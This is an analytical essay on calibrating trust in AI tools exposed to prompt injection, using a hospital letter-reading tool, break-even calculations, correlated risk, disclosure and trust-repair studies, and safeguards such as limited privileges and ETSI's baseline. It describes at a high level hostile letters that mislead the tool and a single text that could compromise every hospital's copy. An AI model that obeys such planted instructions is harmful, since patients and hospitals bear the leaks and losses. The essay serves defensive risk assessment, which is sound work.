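In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley described two ways of using automation badly: misuse, which is relying on it too much, for example by no longer monitoring it properly, and disuse, which is neglecting it, often because of false alarms. False alarms tend to occur when designers ignore how rare the danger is. A filter that checks a hospital's letters for hidden instructions could have the same problem. If one letter in 100,000 is hostile and the filter wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it raises about 1,000 false alarms for every hostile letter, and staff will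 probably start to ignore it.

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* traces both overreliance on automation and rejection of it partly to trust that doesn't match what the system can do. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators at some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

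If calibrated trust is the aim, a fall in trust is a loss only when it leaves trust below what the system deserves. Suppose trust and trustworthiness could be measured on the same scale from 0 to 100, and a system deserved 60. If bad news lowers trust from 90 to 70, people still trust the system too much. If trust falls to 40, they trust it too little, although 40 is closer to the right level than 90 was. Whether they are better off at 40 depends on which mistake does more harm. A hospital that trusts a dosing tool too much may harm a patient, while one that trusts it too little may only pay pharmacists for unnecessary checks.

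A system can deserve trust for one task and not for another, so a single scale is a simplification. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for trust that distinguishes between a system's functions. Banks apply this distinction when they let outside agents read account balances but not move money. Lee and See also want trust to have good resolution, meaning that large differences in capability lead to large differences in trust. If a buyer hears that every model is vulnerable to prompt injection and then trusts them all equally, that trust has poor resolution. In the competition reported by Dziemian and colleagues, attacks succeeded at 17 times the rate against the most vulnerable model as against the least vulnerable.

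Trust can also fall at the wrong time. Customers had most reason to distrust Microsoft 365 Copilot before the EchoLeak flaw became public. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw by the time customers read about it, though it also suggested that Copilot might have others like it.

Few studies measure whether people trust AI as much as it deserves. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, of which 57 measured trust. In 41 of those, researchers asked people how much they trusted the system. Comparing trust with what the system deserved was the least common approach. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues, 2025) found that only 15 of 40 studies defined trust, and no two used the same definition. When a study finds that doctors trust AI less, we therefore usually can't tell whether they are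 right to.

### Two views of lower trust

One view is that distrust of insecure systems is justified and should keep them out of critical work. David C of the NCSC writes that if a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk, it "may not be a good use case for LLMs". He warns buyers about any product that claims to stop prompt injection, because no product can remove the risk completely.

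He also fears that generative AI will repeat the history of SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on databases and few had protected themselves. It took a decade of break-ins and leaks to make safer designs normal. A hospital that waits could avoid most of the damage and still adopt the technology next year. Leaked records can't be taken back, and much of the risk would fall on patients who may never have agreed to it.

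The opposing view is that publicity about flaws can deter uses whose benefits exceed their risks. Doing without AI also harms people when tired staff miss fractures or letters go unread. Strong and colleagues found that 121 of their 140 studies reported favourable results, including better detection of hip fractures by trainee doctors. They caution against treating this as an estimate of AI's benefit, since many studies took place in controlled settings and few measured what happened to patients. But news about email agents is a poor reason for a hospital to reject an ordinary fracture detector and deny its patients whatever benefit it offers. The detector follows no written instructions, so prompt injection doesn't affect it, though an attacker could still alter the images.

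Research on self-driving cars suggests that people might overreact to an attack. UNSW's *One cyberattack could kill trust in autonomous vehicles* (2025) describes studies in the UK and Japan, with early evidence from Australia, in which most participants would never ride in a self-driving car again after a hack. If the cars were safer than human drivers, abandoning them after one attack could lead to many more deaths in ordinary crashes. However, such reactions can fade, as they seem to have among Facebook users affected by the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

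There is also little research on how people react when an attack happens during a ride. *Human-Centric Impacts of Cyberattacks on Autonomous Vehicle User Interactions* points out this gap and describes a study in which people used a simulated driverless taxi during two kinds of cyberattack.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. Someone can think that a hospital should keep language models away from drug doses but would be foolish not to let them sort letters. The decision for each use depends on whether the benefit exceeds the expected loss.

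### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A hospital's tool reads incoming letters and saves £4 of staff time per letter. One letter in 100,000 is hostile, and 5% of hostile letters succeed in misleading the tool. The chance that any given letter leads to a successful attack is

0.00001 × 0.05 = 0.0000005

or one in two million. If the average successful attack costs L, the expected loss per letter is 0.0000005 × L. This is less than £4 only if L is below £8 million.

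The break-even point changes greatly with the assumptions:

| Assumption | The tool pays if the average loss is below |
|---|---|
| As above | £8 million |
| One letter in 1,000 is hostile | £80,000 |
| One letter in 100 is hostile, about the rate in the study of real résumés | £8,000 |
| Only 0.2% of hostile letters succeed | £200 million |

A hospital usually has no reliable estimate of the share of letters that are hostile, and that share could rise once criminals learn that many hospitals use the tool.

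Suppose the average loss is £1 million. The tool then saves £3.50 per letter after allowing for attacks. If managers come to believe from a news story that half of all hostile letters succeed, they will expect attacks to cost £5 per letter, leaving a net loss of £1, and will drop the tool. If the true rate is still 5%, a hospital that receives a million letters a year gives up £3.5 million annually by doing so. If the story is right, it saves £1 million a year. The same fall in trust therefore harms the hospital only if the story is wrong.

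A full calculation would also count harm to patients and ordinary mistakes, both the tool's and those of the staff it replaces. The hospital gets the £4, but a patient whose diagnosis leaks may bear much of the loss. A hospital that counted only its own costs could therefore keep a tool that does more harm than good.

### When one flaw affects every hospital

A shared flaw could ruin an insurer, and it can also upset the hospitals' own calculation. Suppose 200 hospitals use the tool and each reads a million letters a year. Together they save £800 million a year but suffer about 100 successful attacks. If each attack causes the average loss of £1 million, the attacks cost £100 million, leaving a net saving of £700 million.

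Suppose an attacker finds a text that misleads every copy of the tool and sends it to all 200 hospitals in one night. Each hospital could lose more than the £1 million it would lose if attacked alone. A hospital with corrupted records can normally send patients elsewhere and bring in specialists to restore its systems, but it can't do either when every other hospital has the same problem. The hospitals could afford to lose £1 million each, or £200 million in total. If the loss rises to £50 million each, the total is £10 billion, or about 14 years of net savings, and the tool is worth having only if the chance of such a night is below about 7% a year.

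Hospitals can't estimate this chance reliably from a few years of experience. Even if it were 7% a year, the probability of four years without such an attack would be about 75% (0.93⁴). A good record after only a few years is therefore weak evidence against a rare disaster.

One hospital also can't reduce the shared risk much by dropping the tool, since the other 199 would still have it. Each hospital could reasonably adopt the tool even if the health system would be better off without it. A regulator is better placed to weigh this risk, and could require hospitals to use different suppliers or keep staff who can do the work by hand. Using different suppliers would help less against an attack that worked on several models.

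### The disclosure dilemma

Managers can't do such a calculation accurately if nobody tells them about flaws. However, a supplier that discloses a flaw may lose customers to one that stays silent. Silence may preserve trust for a while, but that trust isn't based on how secure the system is.

Experience with a system doesn't show whether it is secure. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) asked 300 people to classify images with an AI's help. Some images showed familiar things, such as a cat or a circle, and others showed obscure animals or invented shapes. When the AI got a familiar image wrong, people were less likely to accept its answer on the next unfamiliar one. Using familiar cases as a test is a sensible way to judge accuracy but not security, because a system can answer every familiar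 question correctly and still follow an instruction hidden in a letter it processes later.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires developers who can't resolve a security threat to tell the organisations that run the system, which must then tell their users. It also requires developers and operators to publish a policy on how they handle vulnerability reports.

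Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often keep it private until the supplier has repaired it, as Aim Labs did with EchoLeak. But a complete repair for prompt injection in general may never come. A supplier can still describe what an attacker could do and which permissions customers should remove, without publishing the text of a working attack. This gives customers most of what they need, although a skilled attacker may be able to work out the attack from the description.

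Prompt disclosure may also reduce trust less than companies fear. In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people built LEGO cars with instructions from an AI assistant that made mistakes. They trusted it more when it openly communicated its mistakes than when it did not try to repair trust, and early communication tended to work better. But people building a car may notice a wrong instruction on their own. When an attack leaves no visible sign, users may learn of it only through the disclosure, which could therefore lower their trust even if disclosing is the right thing to do.

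The reason for a failure also affects how well trust can be restored. *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) describes an experiment in which a human or robot partner led participants into a hazard. The partner then explained either that it had failed to detect the danger or that it had knowingly chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Explaining the failure as an error restored trust in the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while explaining it as a choice restored only trust in its ability. A company that discovers a breach and waits months to tell the victim has made a choice, so it may find trust harder to regain than if it had only been attacked. OpenAI's slow disclosure of the Medicare breach is an example.

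### Trust repair after failures

Apologies and explanations seem to help restore trust, but the effects are often small. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes a meta-analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of 22 studies with 3,763 participants. Apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood called the overall effect so small that it is "not practically meaningful". Repeated failures make trust harder to repair. The World Economic Forum (2023) reports an experiment with 240 people in which a robot's apologies, denials, explanations and promises all failed to fully restore trust after three mistakes.

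Results for chatbots are more encouraging. In *Can “AI” Repair Trust?* (2025), Konopka and Wiesche tested ways to repair trust with 357 people after a chatbot's error. Apologies and explanations both raised trust. In an experiment with 261 people reported by TU Dortmund, human-like responses and explanations restored trust about equally, but more people kept using the chatbot after an explanation. In *Who’s Sorry Now* (2025), 162 people compared apologies for biased answers, fabrications and factual errors. They generally preferred an apology with an explanation, but had no clear preference after a fabrication.

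Some methods can restore trust without making the system any more trustworthy. In *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, Chen, Luo and Yin (2025) asked 512 people to imagine consulting an AI doctor about fish oil and getting questionable advice. Trust recovered more if the AI attributed the problem to its own data rather than to the user, offered emotional support or had a human-like appearance.

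Pareek and colleagues found that telling people an AI model had been updated had an especially strong effect on their trust. In their experiment, the AI gave accurate answers, then made errors, then became accurate again. The errors lowered average trust from 3.94 to 3.20 in the shapes task and from 4.42 to 3.72 in the animals task. Before the final phase, some participants read that the model had been updated, while others read an apology, a promise, a denial or nothing. Although the AI was equally accurate for everyone, those who read about an update trusted it about 0.7 points more than those who read nothing, and more than people had trusted it before it made any errors.

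None of these experiments on repairing trust appears to have involved an attacker, and Mertz and colleagues list security concerns and trust repair after errors as separate topics. The results may not carry over to security failures, because people can often see whether a system has stopped making mistakes, but an assistant usually looks the same after a security patch. A supplier could announce an update that fixes nothing, and customers might trust it more than ever until the next attack, so they need evidence from someone who can check whether the update works.

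### What could justify renewed trust

Several kinds of safeguard could provide such evidence, but they verify different things:

| Safeguard | What someone can verify | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Limited privileges | Which actions the system can take, even if an attacker misleads it | Whether its output is true |
| Independent testing | How often the chosen attacks succeed against one version | Attacks nobody tried, and later versions |
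| Incident reporting | What went wrong, and how often | Incidents nobody detected or reported |
| ETSI's baseline | Whether an organisation has certain protections and procedures | How well they stop attacks |
| Outside audit | Whether the organisation does what it claims | Anything the auditor didn't examine |
| Liability | Who has to pay after a failure | Whether the system is secure |

Attack tests on agent designs strongly support limiting privileges, though there is not yet similar evidence from actual breaches. Limited privileges reduce the harm a successful attack can do, so a hospital doesn't need to know exactly how common attacks are. Suppose the tool in the example could only draft a summary for a clerk, which reduced the average loss from a successful attack to £10,000. The expected loss per letter would be half a penny, and only 50p even if one letter in 1,000 were hostile. A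 false summary could still mislead a doctor, so the hospital would have to include that harm in the £10,000. ETSI requires organisations to give an AI system only the permissions it needs and to assess their risks.

Independent testing can reveal that a supplier's claims are exaggerated, as Nasr and colleagues showed by breaking 12 published defences. Attacks have also succeeded less often in outside tests, which suggests that testing helps make models harder to attack but doesn't show that fewer breaches occurred. ETSI requires security testing before release but only recommends independent testers.

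Some evidence for incident reporting comes from ordinary data breaches. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti studied US state laws that require companies to tell people when their data has leaked. They estimated that these laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6% on average. This modest benefit may have come partly from people protecting themselves after a breach, so it doesn't show that breaches became rarer. Reports of AI incidents might help more if they led other hospitals to remove a dangerous permission before an attacker reached them.

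ETSI (2025) announced its baseline in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223, with 13 principles covering the whole life of an AI system, from design to disposal. The European standard that succeeded it in December separates requirements from recommendations. Operators must keep logs of what the system and its users do, but analysing those logs is only a recommendation. Developers and operators must also design systems to withstand attacks, but ETSI sets no maximum attack success rate, so two hospitals could both meet the standard even if one were much easier to attack.

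ETSI acknowledges that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite these controls. It gives no data on whether organisations that follow the standard have fewer breaches, and the standard is too new to have a long record. A rough comparison is Cyber Essentials, an older British certificate for basic protections in ordinary computing. The UK government says organisations with the certificate make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. Organisations that seek a certificate are probably more careful to begin with, so the certificate may explain only part of this difference.

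An outside audit makes it harder for an organisation to claim protections it doesn't have. The auditor could compare an AI agent's permissions with the hospital's policy, then check a random sample of the agent's actions. The hospital shouldn't be able to choose the sample or hide an unfavourable result. Even a thorough audit of one hospital would probably miss the risk of the same attack hitting 200 hospitals at once. The Cyber Essentials figure is some evidence that outside checks are associated with fewer losses, but it doesn't isolate the effect of auditing and is weak evidence about attacks on language models.

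A supplier's willingness to accept liability for a system can be informative, though it doesn't directly verify anything about the system. In the example with an average loss of £1 million, a supplier that believed the figures could cover all losses from attacks for a little over 50p per letter. If it refused to do so at any reasonable price, the hospital would have to wonder why, though the supplier might only be as uncertain as the insurers are. Liability would also give the supplier a reason to prevent attacks. The liability rules for AI agents are still too unsettled for breach records to show whether this works.

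Compensation is also least reliable when losses are largest. A supplier that owed 200 hospitals £10 billion after one night would probably go bankrupt, leaving hospitals and patients with most of the loss. Limits on the tool's permissions would still protect them.
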